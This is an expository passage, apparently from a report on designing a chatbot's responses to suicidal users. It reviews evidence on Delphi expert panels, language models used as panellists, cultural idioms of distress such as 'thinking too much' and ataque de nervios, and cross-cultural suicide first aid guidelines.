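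That may be true, but the comparison used the senior experts' answers as the standard, so it could not have revealed a mistake the seniors shared. It also concerns exercise, where an experienced coach sees over months whether a programme works. A therapist gets much weaker feedback on suicide prevention, because a patient who stops coming may have recovered, moved away or died. Almost two thirds of the Italian panel had five years or less of professional experience. This calls for some caution about their list, but it doesn't show that a more senior panel would have produced a better one.

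### Changing the people on the panel

*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covers studies of how the choice of panellists affects a panel's judgments, 22 comparing participants within groups and 30 comparing whole groups. Clinicians who perform a procedure tend to judge it appropriate more often than those who don't. People whose own work will be judged by a performance criterion are more critical of it. A psychotherapist on a chatbot panel might similarly favour referral to psychotherapy, but the ratings alone would not be enough to tell whether this was out of self-interest or because therapists see the patients whom therapy helps.

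Hutchings and Raine found no clear pattern in the differences between countries. This is weak evidence about distress across cultures, because differences can be large without all being in the same direction.

Campbell (1999), in *The effect of panel membership and feedback on ratings*, tested the effects of panel composition and feedback together. Family physicians and health care managers in the United Kingdom rated 240 possible indicators of the quality of primary care. After the first round, the researchers randomly assigned half of each profession to see only their own profession's ratings and the other half to see everyone's. Managers gave significantly higher ratings overall. In the second round, the other profession's ratings influenced the panellists who had seen them. A researcher who chooses which ratings to show therefore influences the result, even if every panellist answers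 honestly.

The most detailed experiment involved psychological treatments. *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007) analysed ratings by 346 clinicians in 20 groups, including the postal groups from the comparison of Delphi and face-to-face meetings. On a scale from 1 to 9, the clinicians rated 64 scenarios, such as whether CBT was a good way to improve the physical functioning of a patient with irritable bowel syndrome and symptoms of depression. Some groups contained only GPs, and others also included mental health professionals. The study varied whether groups received a review of the research and whether they were asked to assume realistic or ideal resources.

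Profession made the largest difference to ratings, while age and sex had smaller effects. For patients with chronic fatigue syndrome, GPs rated CBT about 1.2 points lower than mental health professionals did, after adjustment for their group's overall rating. GPs were slightly more favourable than mental health professionals to antidepressants and brief psychodynamic therapy. On a five-point scale with a 70 percent threshold, a gap of the same relative size as the one for CBT could easily determine whether a statement passes.

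These clinicians came from national random samples, but only 6.8 percent of those invited to the meetings and 8.8 percent of those invited to the postal groups took part in the first round. People with strong opinions on psychological treatment may have been more willing to give up their time. Hutchings and colleagues found the postal groups' Delphi ratings more reliable than the ratings from the meetings. Kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.88 and 0.89 for the postal groups and 0.41 and 0.65 for the meetings. Part of that advantage may come from taking the median of more people's ratings, since the postal groups had about 42 members each and the groups that met had about 11.

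Researchers in the same programme compared published evidence with the ratings of the 16 groups that met, and the two agreed in only 51 percent of scenarios. Agreement was more likely if the researchers had supplied a literature review, or if the evidence fitted what clinicians already believed. GP-only groups matched the evidence more often than mixed groups did. Hutchings and Raine still prefer mixed panels because such panels can consider a wider range of opinions. That is a good reason to use a mixed panel on distress, where patients, counsellors and physicians notice different risks, but a wider range of opinions does not necessarily make the average rating more accurate.

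### Moving towards the truth or towards the majority

If panellists change their answers between rounds, they may have learned something, or they may have become uncomfortable disagreeing with the group. In the data Carpenter and colleagues analysed, a clinician's second rating moved about 0.3 points towards the group's median for every point between the first rating and that median. If everyone moved by that proportion, the spread of ratings would shrink by 30 percent. An interquartile range of 2 would become 1.4, and a statement that had failed the Italian study's condition would pass it, even if no panellist had learned anything about suicide.

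Conformity may not account for all of that movement. Someone who gives an unusually high rating one day tends to give a more ordinary one another day, because part of any extreme answer is chance. All 20 groups received feedback, so the experiment cannot separate this effect from the group's influence. Sincere reconsideration also plays a part. Fish and colleagues studied three Delphi surveys that helped to choose which outcomes medical trials should measure. Most participants changed at least one score, and more outcomes reached consensus in the second round than in the first. One important reason for the changes was that seeing other people's scores led participants to consider why an outcome might matter to someone else. A clinician who had never thought about how a hotline number sounds to a frightened user could rightly change a rating for the same reason.

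Experiments on questions with known answers can show whether changes in a panel's answers make them more accurate. Rowe and Wright counted 16 comparisons between Delphi and a plain average of separate estimates. Delphi was more accurate in 12, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. Compared with ordinary group discussion, it was more accurate in five cases, less accurate in one and equally accurate in one. In another experiment, *Comparing face to face meetings nominal groups Delphi and prediction markets* (2010), Delphi was again more accurate than a simple average, whereas nominal groups added little accuracy. Participants nevertheless found the nominal groups highly cooperative and effective, so a panel's satisfaction with the process is a poor guide to its accuracy.

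These results answer part of Sackman's complaint that nobody had validated Delphi. But Rowe and Wright concede that the experimenters often used students, questions from almanacs and simplified feedback. A harsh critic could conclude that the experiments tested different techniques under one name and provide little evidence about Delphi itself. Rowe and Wright prefer to treat the variations as evidence about which parts of a loosely defined method work. That is a fair defence only of Delphi studies that are run carefully.

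The type of feedback seems to matter most. In several of the experiments Rowe and Wright reviewed, people who answered again without any feedback did at least as well as people who saw the group's average. Their own 1996 experiment compared three conditions: no feedback, averages without reasons, and reasons without averages. People who received reasons changed their answers less often, but their changes tended to make them more accurate. The larger changes in the other two conditions tended not to improve accuracy. Panellists can check a reason against what they know, but can learn from an average only that other people disagree.

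The experimental evidence does not suggest that people simply give in to the majority. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) asked 252 people recruited online to make ten yes-or-no forecasts. After each forecast, participants saw between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons, with twice as many disagreeing with them as agreeing. Participants changed at most just over one answer in ten. Changes for the better and for the worse were about equally common, so accuracy did not improve overall. However, the participants were not experts and had no reputation to protect, and yes-or-no questions do not allow the small shifts that can bring a panel's ratings to the threshold for consensus.

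Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, explain that a second round helps only if panellists who are further from the truth move more than those closer to it. Anonymity removes some obstacles to this, but panellists can still mistake confidence for knowledge, and a visible consensus can pull people away from a minority view that is right. Bolger and Wright recommend asking for detailed reasoning and making sure the panel considers every argument. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, similarly conclude that changing one's mind is most likely to be appropriate in a varied group that protects minority opinion.

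Changing the feedback that panellists receive won't always change the result. In *A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies*, MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues found no evidence that the type of feedback affected the results when patients and health professionals chose outcomes for prostate cancer trials, but those panellists agreed strongly from the start. Clinicians may well disagree strongly at first about a statement such as "The chatbot should respect a user's request not to involve the family", so the design of the feedback could matter much more there.

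### When a profession changes its mind

Widespread agreement in suicide prevention has not always lasted. In the 1970s, clinicians in the United States began asking suicidal patients to promise, aloud or in writing, not to harm themselves. These "no-suicide contracts" became common despite little evidence that they prevented suicide. In its 2003 practice guideline on suicidal behaviour, the American Psychiatric Association warned that clinicians overvalued them. It said that a contract could not replace a careful assessment, and that a patient's agreeing to one did not show that it was safe to send the patient home. Many clinicians now prefer a safety plan, a short written list of the person's warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact.

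No-suicide contracts came from professional habit rather than a Delphi process, but a panel recruited while they were standard practice might well have endorsed them. Its members would have had relevant experience, but also similar training and similar worries about being blamed for a death, which a signed promise seemed to ease. Most patients who signed a contract would have survived without one, so each clinician would have seen the contracts appear to work repeatedly. Asking more clinicians would not have corrected the error, because they all had the same misleading experience. Patients might have pointed out that someone can sign a promise to end a difficult conversation.

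A chatbot could easily repeat the mistake by asking the writer of the example message to promise to stay safe until tomorrow and treating a "yes" as reassurance. The change of opinion shows why a developer should record a panel's reasons for a rule as well as the percentage who endorsed it. If a reason turns out to be wrong, the developer knows which rules to reconsider. The change doesn't prove that safety plans work, let alone that a chatbot can draw one up with someone it can't see.

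### Language models as panellists

Delphi studies are slow, and experts drop out between rounds, so researchers have begun asking language models instead. Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, repeated a study in which 24 experts had predicted how AI would change pathology by 2030. The experts had answered 180 questions on scales from 1 to 7 and reached consensus, defined as an interquartile range of 1 or less, on 141 of them.

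In 2024, Pantanowitz and colleagues put reworded versions of the questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, asking each question five times at each of three temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is). They treated each set of five answers as a panel. Depending on the model and setting, these panels reached consensus on 150 to 180 questions. Llama 3's answers at temperature zero reached consensus on all 180, including the 39 on which the human experts had not. Yet its ratings differed significantly from the experts' on 46.1 percent of the questions, and were often more optimistic about AI.

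The rate of consensus is high because a model at temperature zero almost always picks the most likely next word, so its five answers to one question are nearly identical. If the errors of five panellists have a correlation of 1, the formula above gives 5 / (1 + 4) = 1, so the panel is equivalent to a single panellist. Pantanowitz and colleagues warn that the models' consensus reflects internal consistency and is not evidence of greater validity. The five runs also had no access to each other's answers, so no answer could be revised in response to an objection, which is the main reason for holding a second round.

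At higher temperatures, the models' answers differed significantly from the experts' less often, and for GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.7 they did so only 2.8 percent of the time. But five scattered ratings are too few to reveal most differences from a panel of 24, so this is weak evidence for Pantanowitz and colleagues' view that more randomness made the answers more realistic. GPT-4o at 0.7 matched the experts' medians most often, but on only 46.7 percent of questions. The original study was freely available, so it may also have been in the models' training data.

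Models have improved greatly since 2024, and a current one would probably give better-informed answers, but five runs of it would still share its mistakes. A panel of models from different companies would be more varied, but those models learn from much of the same text. If that text contains far more advice on suicide from America than from, say, rural Cambodia, the models could agree on an American answer for a Cambodian user.

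Speed and Metwally, who did their work at Google Research, propose a hybrid in which an AI model assists a small human panel. They argue mainly on practical grounds that large panels are expensive and tiring, and that senior experts spend time searching the literature that they could spend on judgment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro summarises an approved set of sources and also answers the questionnaire as a separate respondent. About six senior experts give ratings with written reasons, and a human facilitator compares the reasoning.

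One study tested whether Gemini could reproduce the conclusions of six published expert consensus documents, on subjects such as insomnia, concussion and back pain, using only public evidence that predated each document. The results section reports that Gemini fully matched 38 of 40 conclusions (95 percent), but the discussion section gives 84 percent of 32, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. Gemini's training data may also have included the published conclusions, and limiting its sources doesn't remove what it learned in training. A match shows that Gemini can predict what experts will conclude, including any errors they make.

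In the second test, Gemini and six sleep experts answered the same 20 questions on insomnia and took the same side on 19. They differed over a newer class of sleeping drug, which Gemini endorsed without reservation because it worked in the short term, while the experts worried about missing long-term data and limits on prescribing. Gemini never gave reasons based on practical experience or feasibility, and never explained how advice should change over the course of treatment. A panel on suicide needs these kinds of reasons most. For example, research may support giving a crisis number, but a counsellor will know that callers sometimes hang up after twenty minutes on hold.

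The most useful part of Speed and Metwally's proposal, which does not depend on AI, is to classify a result as "conditional consensus" when experts give different ratings for compatible reasons. In the study of strength training, 94 of 159 items fell into this category. An ordinary percentage threshold would have hidden why the experts' ratings differed. For the example message, one clinician might rate "Encourage contact with family" as 5 and another as 2, although both believe it depends on whether the user is safe at home. A developer could write a much better rule from that condition than from an average rating of 3.5. The method's weakness is that a single facilitator decides whether the reasons are compatible, and a facilitator who hopes for agreement may overestimate it.

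AI can also rewrite statements that fail. In the study by Nello and colleagues, human reviewers revised the failed statements for one panel, and an AI system revised them for the other, with human checks. The number of accepted statements rose from 20 to 26 on the first panel and from 13 to 24 on the second. One statement on safety monitoring rose from 7 of 16 votes to 12 of 16, exactly the required 75 percent. A revision can gain votes because it removes an ambiguity or adds evidence, but also because it makes the claim hard to object to and of little use to a developer, like "Manage risk" in the study of youth chat services.

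An AI summary of the research could help a panel's judgments match the evidence, as the literature review did for the English clinicians. But it would also give every panellist the same source, so one omission could mislead them all. Researchers could limit the damage by asking panellists to rate each rule before they read the summary, then publishing those first ratings alongside the final ones. If support for a rule rose from 50 to 90 percent, readers would know that much of the agreement depended on the summary and could check the summary's accuracy.

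## How the expression of distress differs between cultures

People learn how to describe suffering from those around them. *Cultural Concepts of Distress*, from Maricopa Community Colleges, includes the phrase "I feel blue". Most Americans would understand that the speaker is sad, but a word-for-word translation would confuse listeners in many other countries. The opening of the example message, "I have been thinking too much and my chest burns at night", could likewise be ordinary to people who grew up with the phrase but obscure to a panel in Padua or New York.

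### Idioms, syndromes and explanations

The anthropologist Mark Nichter introduced the term "idiom of distress" in 1981. In a 2010 article, *Idioms of Distress Revisited*, he defined them as "socially and culturally resonant means of experiencing and expressing distress in local ...". An idiom can be a phrase, a bodily complaint or a habit. Some people show distress by asking for one medical test after another, refusing medicine or smoking more. The distress may be mild or disabling, and a listener cannot judge how severe it is from the idiom alone.

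The American Psychiatric Association adopted the term "cultural concept of distress" in its diagnostic manual, DSM-5 (2013), to describe how cultural groups experience, understand and communicate suffering. The manual and its 2022 text revision distinguish three types. A cultural idiom is a shared way of talking about distress. A cultural syndrome is a group of symptoms that people in a community recognise as belonging together. A cultural explanation is a shared account of what causes the distress. The same expression can belong to more than one type. According to *"Thinking a Lot" Among the Khwe of South Africa*, DSM-5 lists *kufungisisa*, a Shona term from Zimbabwe for "thinking too much", as both an idiom and an explanation.

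Two further terms come from the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman. An explanatory model is how a particular patient, relative or doctor understands an illness, its cause and what might help. Two people who both complain of thinking too much have different explanatory models if one blames debt and the other blames a spirit. The category fallacy is assuming that a symptom means the same thing everywhere because researchers can find it everywhere. *Expressions of psychological distress in Sierra Leone* cites a review showing that this mistake is still common. In most research on local experiences of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) outside North America and Europe, researchers relied on fixed lists of symptoms from international manuals without checking whether the lists were relevant or complete.

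In *Cultural Dimensions of Depression in Bangladesh*, Selim (2010) gave 42 adults in two villages a short description of a depressed person. An earlier survey had used the word *bishonnota*, the literal translation of "depression", but hardly anyone recognised it. The villagers took the condition to be *chinta rog*, "worry illness", and talked about bodily symptoms, mentioning sadness when Selim asked further questions. A chatbot that asked these villagers whether they had *bishonnota* would have learned very little, even if its Bengali was good.

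Western countries have idioms of distress too, and Nichter criticises the habit of calling only other people's ways of suffering "cultural". Psychiatric terms can also become idioms. Someone who says "that job gave me PTSD" may be reporting a diagnosis or complaining about the job. *Approaching "highly sensitive person" as a cultural concept of distress* applies the same idea to a popular label that some patients with bipolar disorder use for themselves.

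### "Thinking too much"

*Thinking too much* (Kaiser, Haroz and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 138 publications that mentioned the idiom in its title, 60 of them from Africa and 41 from Southeast Asia. The phrase usually refers to worry, going over the same problem repeatedly, or unwanted thoughts. One person compared it to a cassette tape going round and round. The thoughts may concern one problem or many, and may be about the present or, as Cambodian survivors of the Pol Pot years often reported, the past.

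In 48 publications, people mainly treated the idiom "thinking too much" as a symptom of something else, in 38 as a condition in its own right, and in 27 as the cause of another problem. Forty-two publications reported physical effects, most often tiredness or poor sleep, headaches and loss of appetite. Chest pain and palpitations were less common and came up mostly among South and Southeast Asian populations. Of the 53 publications that named a cause of thinking too much, 37 mentioned troubled relationships and 36 mentioned poverty or other economic and social barriers.

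The idiom "thinking too much" overlaps with depression, anxiety and PTSD, but it is hard to measure how much. Most researchers who compared it with a diagnosis only noted that the symptoms looked similar. The few who used screening questionnaires found that people who reported thinking too much had higher scores for depression and anxiety. Among Cambodian refugees, it was one of the best signs for distinguishing three levels of PTSD severity. However, Ugandan patients with depression did not dwell on sadness or loss of pleasure in the way the textbook definition suggests. In other studies, people given descriptions of fictional patients sometimes applied the phrase to depression and sometimes to schizophrenia.

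Sometimes the phrase doesn't describe an illness. Kaiser and colleagues discuss Yarris's study of Nicaraguan grandmothers who were raising their grandchildren while their daughters worked abroad. The grandmothers were grateful for the money their daughters sent, but they worried about the daughters' safety and felt abandoned. They used *pensando mucho* ("thinking a lot") to express both worry and a moral complaint about what had happened to the family. A chatbot that responded with a list of depression symptoms would have missed most of what they meant.

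The idiom can also signal danger. In 14 of the 138 publications, people believed that thinking too much could lead to death, including by suicide, and in 19 they believed it could lead to madness. *Reflechi twòp--thinking too much*, a study in Haiti's Central Plateau, links the Haitian version to sadness, severe mental disorder, suicide and hardship. These figures mostly reflect people's beliefs. The researchers did not track how many people who used the phrase later attempted suicide, so a developer cannot estimate risk from them. The low count for death is not reassuring either, because 77 of the publications mentioned the idiom only briefly and may not have covered death.

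### Attacks of wind and nerves

Some Cambodians experience distress as a *khyâl* attack. Cambodians understand *khyâl* as a wind-like substance that flows through the body with the blood. In an attack, it surges upwards and causes dizziness, palpitations and fear of death. A Western clinician might well recognise a panic attack, but the person's fears follow from the idea of rising wind. For instance, they may fear that their arms and legs will stop working because nothing is flowing through them. Kaiser and colleagues report that Cambodians believe thinking too much can cause *khyâl* attacks and even heart attacks. A Cambodian who mentions racing thoughts and chest pain together might therefore be describing a single problem.

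*Ataque de nervios* ("attack of nerves") is a way of expressing distress among Spanish speakers from the Caribbean. A person may tremble, scream, cry and struggle for breath, often after a family quarrel. In a Puerto Rican community sample, a distressing event had directly provoked 92 percent of first attacks, and 71 percent of people felt better afterwards. Neither a direct trigger nor relief afterwards is typical of panic disorder.

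There is stronger statistical evidence linking *ataques* to suicide risk. Guarnaccia and colleagues (1993) found that the odds of having had suicidal thoughts were 6.2 times as high among Puerto Ricans who had experienced an *ataque* as among those who had not, and the odds of having attempted suicide were 8.1 times as high. In a national sample of Latinos in the United States, Lewis-Fernández and colleagues (2009) found that a history of *ataques* was still associated with suicidality after adjustment for other factors, whereas a history of anxiety, depression or substance use disorder was not. A chatbot that responded to the word "depression" but dismissed "nerves" would therefore have ignored the more informative of the two. These are lifetime associations, so they justify asking about suicide after someone mentions an *ataque*, but they don't show that the person is in immediate danger.

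### Bodily and psychological symptoms

Psychiatrists have long contrasted Chinese patients, who complain of physical symptoms, with Western patients, who complain about their moods. In 1982 Kleinman published a study of 100 Chinese patients diagnosed with neurasthenia, a condition defined by fatigue, poor sleep and pain. He found that 87 also met the criteria for major depression. Concluding that they "really" had depression rather than neurasthenia would be a category fallacy, since a Chinese doctor could as easily have diagnosed many depressed Americans with neurasthenia.

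Later research found large differences in what patients report first. In a 2001 study by Parker and colleagues, 60 percent of depressed Malaysian Chinese patients first reported bodily symptoms, compared with 13 percent of depressed white Australian patients. A common explanation is stigma, since a headache is a safer reason to see a doctor where mental illness brings shame on a family.

The difference also depends on how researchers ask about symptoms. *The cultural shaping of depression* (Ryder et al., 2008) compared the symptoms that Chinese and Euro-Canadian outpatients reported spontaneously, in a structured interview and on a questionnaire. Chinese patients reported more bodily symptoms spontaneously and in the interview, but not on the questionnaire. Euro-Canadian patients reported more psychological symptoms with all three methods, and this difference was larger and more consistent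 than the difference in bodily symptoms. The Western tendency to describe distress in terms of mood may therefore be more unusual than the Chinese tendency to report bodily symptoms.

A chatbot usually begins with only what the user volunteers, and differences in emphasis are likely to show there. The user in the example message mentions a burning chest, which gives a chatbot little evidence about whether they are also sad. A follow-up question may bring out what the user hasn't mentioned, as it did with sadness in Bangladesh.

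"Somatic East, psychological West" is too crude a rule for several other reasons. *How is depression experienced around the world?* (Haroz, Ritchey and colleagues, 2017) reviewed qualitative studies from many countries. The most common features of depression were sadness, fatigue and trouble sleeping, which include both psychological and physical symptoms. Many other common features are missing from the DSM's diagnostic criteria, and therefore from standard questionnaires. Two of the DSM criteria, poor concentration and agitated or slowed movement, rarely came up. The Turkish-speaking immigrants to Britain in *An ox sitting on One's chest* talked about "nerves" and *sıkıntı*, a general sense of dread or feeling unwell, but also about guilt, worthlessness and not wanting to live. The East-West division also leaves out Africa and Latin America, where many of the idioms above come from.

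### What language models do with these differences

In *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, Sakai, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models reflect cultural differences in how people express distress. They used GPT-4o and four small open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. A sixth model, trained specifically for mental health, failed to give usable answers. The researchers asked each model to play a person with depression from Japan, China, India, the United States, Canada or Australia, and to choose one, three or five symptoms from a list of five bodily and nine psychological symptoms. Some prompts told the model to consider the person's culture, and others only named the nationality. The researchers ran each combination 100 times.

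The measure of cultural alignment was

A = P(bodily symptom | Eastern persona) − P(bodily symptom | Western persona).

A positive value means that the model chose bodily symptoms more often for the Eastern personas, as expected from the clinical literature. With English prompts, the models showed this pattern in only 3 of 30 settings. When they could choose three or five symptoms, the difference between Eastern and Western personas was typically only 0.03 to 0.05 in either direction.

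Sakai and colleagues then prompted the Eastern personas in Japanese, Chinese and Hindi. Alignment rose in 15 of 30 settings, and the average change was close to zero (p = 0.90). DeepSeek improved in every setting, a statistically significant gain overall, while GPT-4o got worse in every setting. Prompting in local languages therefore helped some models but did not reliably improve alignment.

With both English and local-language prompts, the models chose the same few symptoms much more often than others. On a scale where 1 means that a model chose a symptom whenever it could, fatigue scored 0.62 in English and 0.64 in the local languages, depressed mood scored 0.59 and 0.60, and suicidal thoughts scored 0.00 and 0.06. Sakai and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the models less likely to mention suicide. If so, the same training could make a model worse at recognising suicidal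 thoughts, which are among the symptoms it most needs to notice.

A low score on this test isn't entirely a bad sign. A model could get a perfect score by giving every Indian persona a headache and every Canadian persona a low mood, but a chatbot that made the same assumptions about its users would often be wrong. The more worrying result is that the models' descriptions of depression hardly changed when they were told to consider culture.

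A second study, *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (Xu and Hu, 2026), tested whether GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B give the same judgments on matching material in English and Chinese. The models first answered questionnaires that measure stigma, and scores were generally higher in Chinese. On a five-point scale of shame about seeking help, with items such as "It would make me feel inferior to ask a therapist for help", GPT-4o averaged 2.33 in English and 2.86 in Chinese, and Qwen3 averaged 2.20 and 2.41.

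Xu and Hu gave the models each item 100 times in each language, at a temperature of zero. Like the panels of identical model runs in the previous section, these repeats add almost no independent information, so the result is less certain than the very small p-values suggest. But most of the differences remained when Xu and Hu raised the temperature to 1.

In the first of two practical tasks, the models had to spot conversations that contained stigmatising remarks about mental illness. GPT-4o caught 46.6 percent of them in English and 42.8 percent in Chinese. Qwen3's detection rate fell further, from 54.7 percent in English to 44.1 percent in Chinese. False alarms were rare in both languages.

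In the second task, the models rated social media posts as showing minimal, mild, moderate or severe depression. Neither model rated more than 45 percent of posts correctly in either language, and both underestimated severity more often in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o underestimated severity only in Chinese for 43 posts and only in English for 11. For Qwen3, the numbers were 46 and 17. This difference was greatest for moderate and severe cases, where a low rating could do the most harm.

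The study shows that changing the language of a message can change a model's rating of how serious it is. A developer who tested a threshold only in English could unknowingly be applying a less sensitive one to Chinese users. However, the Chinese posts were machine translations of English originals, so the study does not show how well the models interpret the way Chinese speakers write about distress.

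The evidence is more encouraging for posts that people wrote in their own languages. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Raihan, Puspo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models detected depression or suicidal thoughts in eight collections of posts in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. The best model on each collection had an F1 score between 0.84 and 0.95. F1 combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Experts labeled only half of the collections, so some of these scores may measure agreement with non-experts' judgments.

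Raihan and colleagues also report that scores dropped when they translated the posts into English and back. With plain prompts, however, the drop is exactly 0.18 for Llama and exactly 0.15 for another model, R1, on all eight collections. Separate measurements in six languages would hardly ever produce such uniform drops, so it would be unwise to rely on their size until someone repeats the experiment.

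All three studies used models that companies have since replaced with much more capable ones. Newer models may well handle idioms better, but a developer would have to test that in each language, preferably with messages written by native speakers.

### Why a list of English phrases fails

Suppose a behaviour specification requires a chatbot to check for suicide risk whenever a message contains "want to die", "hopeless", "depressed" or "better off without me". The example message would trigger the check because of its third sentence. It would not if the user had stopped after the first sentence, or had written the third as "I am a weight on this house". A message from a Puerto Rican user who wrote only about an attack of nerves would not trigger the check either. However, the check would run if a footballer wrote "The team would be better off without me in goal, so I'm moving to defence".

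Adding "thinking too much" to the list would catch more people like the writer of the example message, but it would also flag the Nicaraguan grandmothers and many students before an exam. Health workers have had this problem before. Nichter describes how some women in South India complain of vaginal discharge to express distress. Public health researchers worried that such complaints made symptom checklists less useful for finding infections. Other women with the same symptom hid it because their neighbours associated it with infidelity, so a checklist could miss women who had infections as well as flag women who didn't.

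Giving an AI system a longer list of idioms would help only a little. Nichter endorses a warning by Kirmayer and Young that the meanings people express through idioms are often fragmentary, tentative and even contradictory. Researchers have tried to build local idioms into questionnaires and treatments, usually after interviewing people in the community, but *The integration of idioms of distress into mental health assessments and interventions* (Cork, Kaiser and White, 2019) found no consensus on how to do it. A developer would do better to describe the meaning the system should recognize, such as a belief that others would benefit from one's absence, and to give examples of it from several languages. The system could then respond to an ambiguous idiom by asking what the person means instead of raising an alarm.

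Clinicians already have such questions in the Cultural Formulation Interview, which DSM-5 introduced. It has 16 open-ended questions in four areas. The table adapts some of them to the example message.

| Area of the interview | What the chatbot could ask | What it might learn |
|---|---|---|
| The problem in the person's own terms | "How would you describe this to someone you trust? What troubles you most about it?" | Whether the thoughts, the chest or the family is the main worry |
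| Causes, context and support | "Why do you think this is happening? Does anything at home make it better or worse?" | Debt, grief, a belief about rising wind, or violence |
| Coping and past help | "What have you tried so far? Has anything helped?" | Prayer, drinking, earlier treatment or an earlier crisis |
| Help wanted now | "What kind of help would be most useful to you? Is there anything that makes it hard to get?" | Why the user does not want to talk to the family |

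A user's reason for not talking about their distress could change the conversation considerably. It could be fear, shame, a wish to spare the family worry, or the belief, which Kaiser and colleagues found in two studies, that talking about one's problems can bring misfortune on others. The chatbot's wording matters too. *Nepali concepts of psychological trauma* (Kohrt and Hruschka, 2010) found that distress of the "heart-mind" was a socially acceptable reason to seek treatment in Nepal, while talk of a disordered "brain-mind" added to stigma. A chatbot can avoid some mistakes of this kind by repeating the user's own words, such as "thinking too much", instead of translating them into a diagnosis. It also doesn't need to guess the user's nationality to ask about any of this.

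Clinicians use the interview when they have time for a conversation, but a chatbot should not put all 16 questions to someone before asking about suicide. The example message already gives enough reason to ask. The chatbot should also ask about the chest symptom separately, because it could miss a medical emergency if it treats every bodily complaint as sadness.

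## Which responses experts in different countries endorse

Experts in two countries may recommend the same help even if people there describe distress differently. The best evidence on whether they do comes from more than a dozen Delphi studies of suicide first aid, which is the help a friend, relative or colleague can give until the person reaches professional care or the crisis passes. This excludes counselling and therapy, so the panels had to decide what an ordinary person should do, a question similar to the one a chatbot developer faces.

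### One questionnaire and many panels

Kelly, Jorm and colleagues (2008), in *Development of mental health first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour*, turned advice from professional and popular writing into 114 statements about how to help a suicidal person. Panels of 22 professionals, 10 people who had been suicidal and 6 carers, all from developed English-speaking countries, accepted 30 of the statements. Ross, Kelly and Jorm (2014) updated the guidelines in *Re-development of mental health first aid guidelines for suicidal ideation and behaviour*, for which panels rated 436 statements and accepted 164. Trainers use the accepted statements in Mental Health First Aid, an Australian course for the public that has spread to more than 25 countries.

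Researchers elsewhere started from one of these two lists. Panellists used much the same five ratings as in the study by Bailey et al., with "don't know/depends" in the middle. A statement usually passed if at least 80 percent of a panel rated it "essential" or "important". If 70 to 79 percent did, the panel usually voted on it again. The researchers then rewrote the accepted statements as plain advice.

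Three papers titled *Mental Health First Aid guidelines for helping a suicidal person* report on panels of 30 professionals in India (Colucci, Kelly and colleagues, 2010), 34 in the Philippines (Colucci and colleagues, 2010) and 32 in Japan (Colucci and colleagues, 2011). Colucci, Kelly and colleagues told the Indian panel that the statements on the list came from English-speaking Western countries, that some might not suit India, and that useful local ones would be missing. Comments from the three panels led to 116 new statements. Indian panellists suggested contacting the elders of the person's community, and Japanese panellists suggested treating a sudden urge to tidy one's room as a warning sign.

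### What eight panels agreed on

Jorm, Ross and Colucci (2018) compared six studies in *Cross-cultural generalizability of suicide first aid actions*. Each was run with the help of at least one of them. Two of the studies had separate panels of professionals and consumer advocates (people who speak for users of mental health services), so there were eight panels across the six studies.

| Study | Panels | Statements rated | Statements accepted |
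|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 41 professionals; 35 consumer advocates | 436 | 164 |
| India | 30 professionals | 168 | 71 |
| Philippines | 34 professionals | 186 | 102 |
| Japan | 32 professionals | 176 | 56 |
| Sri Lanka | 14 professionals | 531 | 304 |
| Refugees and immigrants | 34 professionals; 17 consumer advocates (7 people sat on both panels) | 553 | 345 |

All eight panels endorsed 18 of the statements. Four concern the helper's attitude. The helper should know the warning signs, appear calm and confident, take every suicidal thought seriously even if the person has no plan, and keep in mind that the effort to help may fail. Five are about listening. The helper should express empathy, say that they care and want to help, and let the person talk about their feelings, their suicidal thoughts and their reasons for wanting to die.

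Six more are questions for the helper to ask. Five are about whether the person has a plan, has decided when to carry it out, has begun to prepare, has been using drugs or alcohol, and has attempted suicide before. The sixth is about what has supported them in the past and whether it is still available. The other three statements are that the helper should work with the person to keep them safe instead of acting alone, that the helper should involve them in deciding who else learns about the crisis, and that a safety plan should include contacts available day and night, such as a helpline, a professional or a relative.

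Advice to see a professional is not among the 18 statements. Jorm and colleagues suggest this is because the questionnaires did not consistently include it and because professional help may be scarce in some of the countries. The advice to ask someone directly about suicidal thoughts is also missing, although a helper would normally ask about these before asking about a plan. A statement could be left off the list because one panel never saw it. Only 74 statements were rated by all eight panels, so the 18 are about a quarter of those that could have qualified. Jorm and colleagues describe the 18 as a minimal consensus.

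The panels in India, the Philippines and Sri Lanka, the three lower-middle-income countries in the comparison, agreed on another 15 statements. They said the helper should ask directly about suicidal thoughts, use the word "suicide", distinguish definite plans from vague remarks such as "what's the point?", and call a professional right away if the person is psychotic. They also said the person should do most of the talking and the helper should not argue about suicidal thoughts.

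Several of the 15 extra statements are meant to give hope. The helper should explain that suicidal thoughts may come from a treatable disorder and that nobody has to act on them. The helper should also talk about the good things in the person's life, the person's strengths, and ties such as children, and help with specific problems. The rest are about getting through the crisis safely by keeping dangerous items out of reach, asking relatives or housemates to help with this, and choosing an activity that has helped the person cope before. Jorm and colleagues warn that the extra statements may not reflect a cultural difference, because three panels can agree on more statements than eight can.

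To measure agreement more broadly, they took the percentage of each panel that endorsed each statement and correlated these percentages between panels. A correlation of 1 would mean that two panels' percentages rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship. Correlations were above 0.8 between the English-speaking panels and the refugee and immigrant panels, and lowest, at 0.60 to 0.79, between the English-speaking and Asian panels. At 0.60, one panel's percentages account for only 36 percent of the variation in the other's, so the two panels could still disagree considerably about particular statements.

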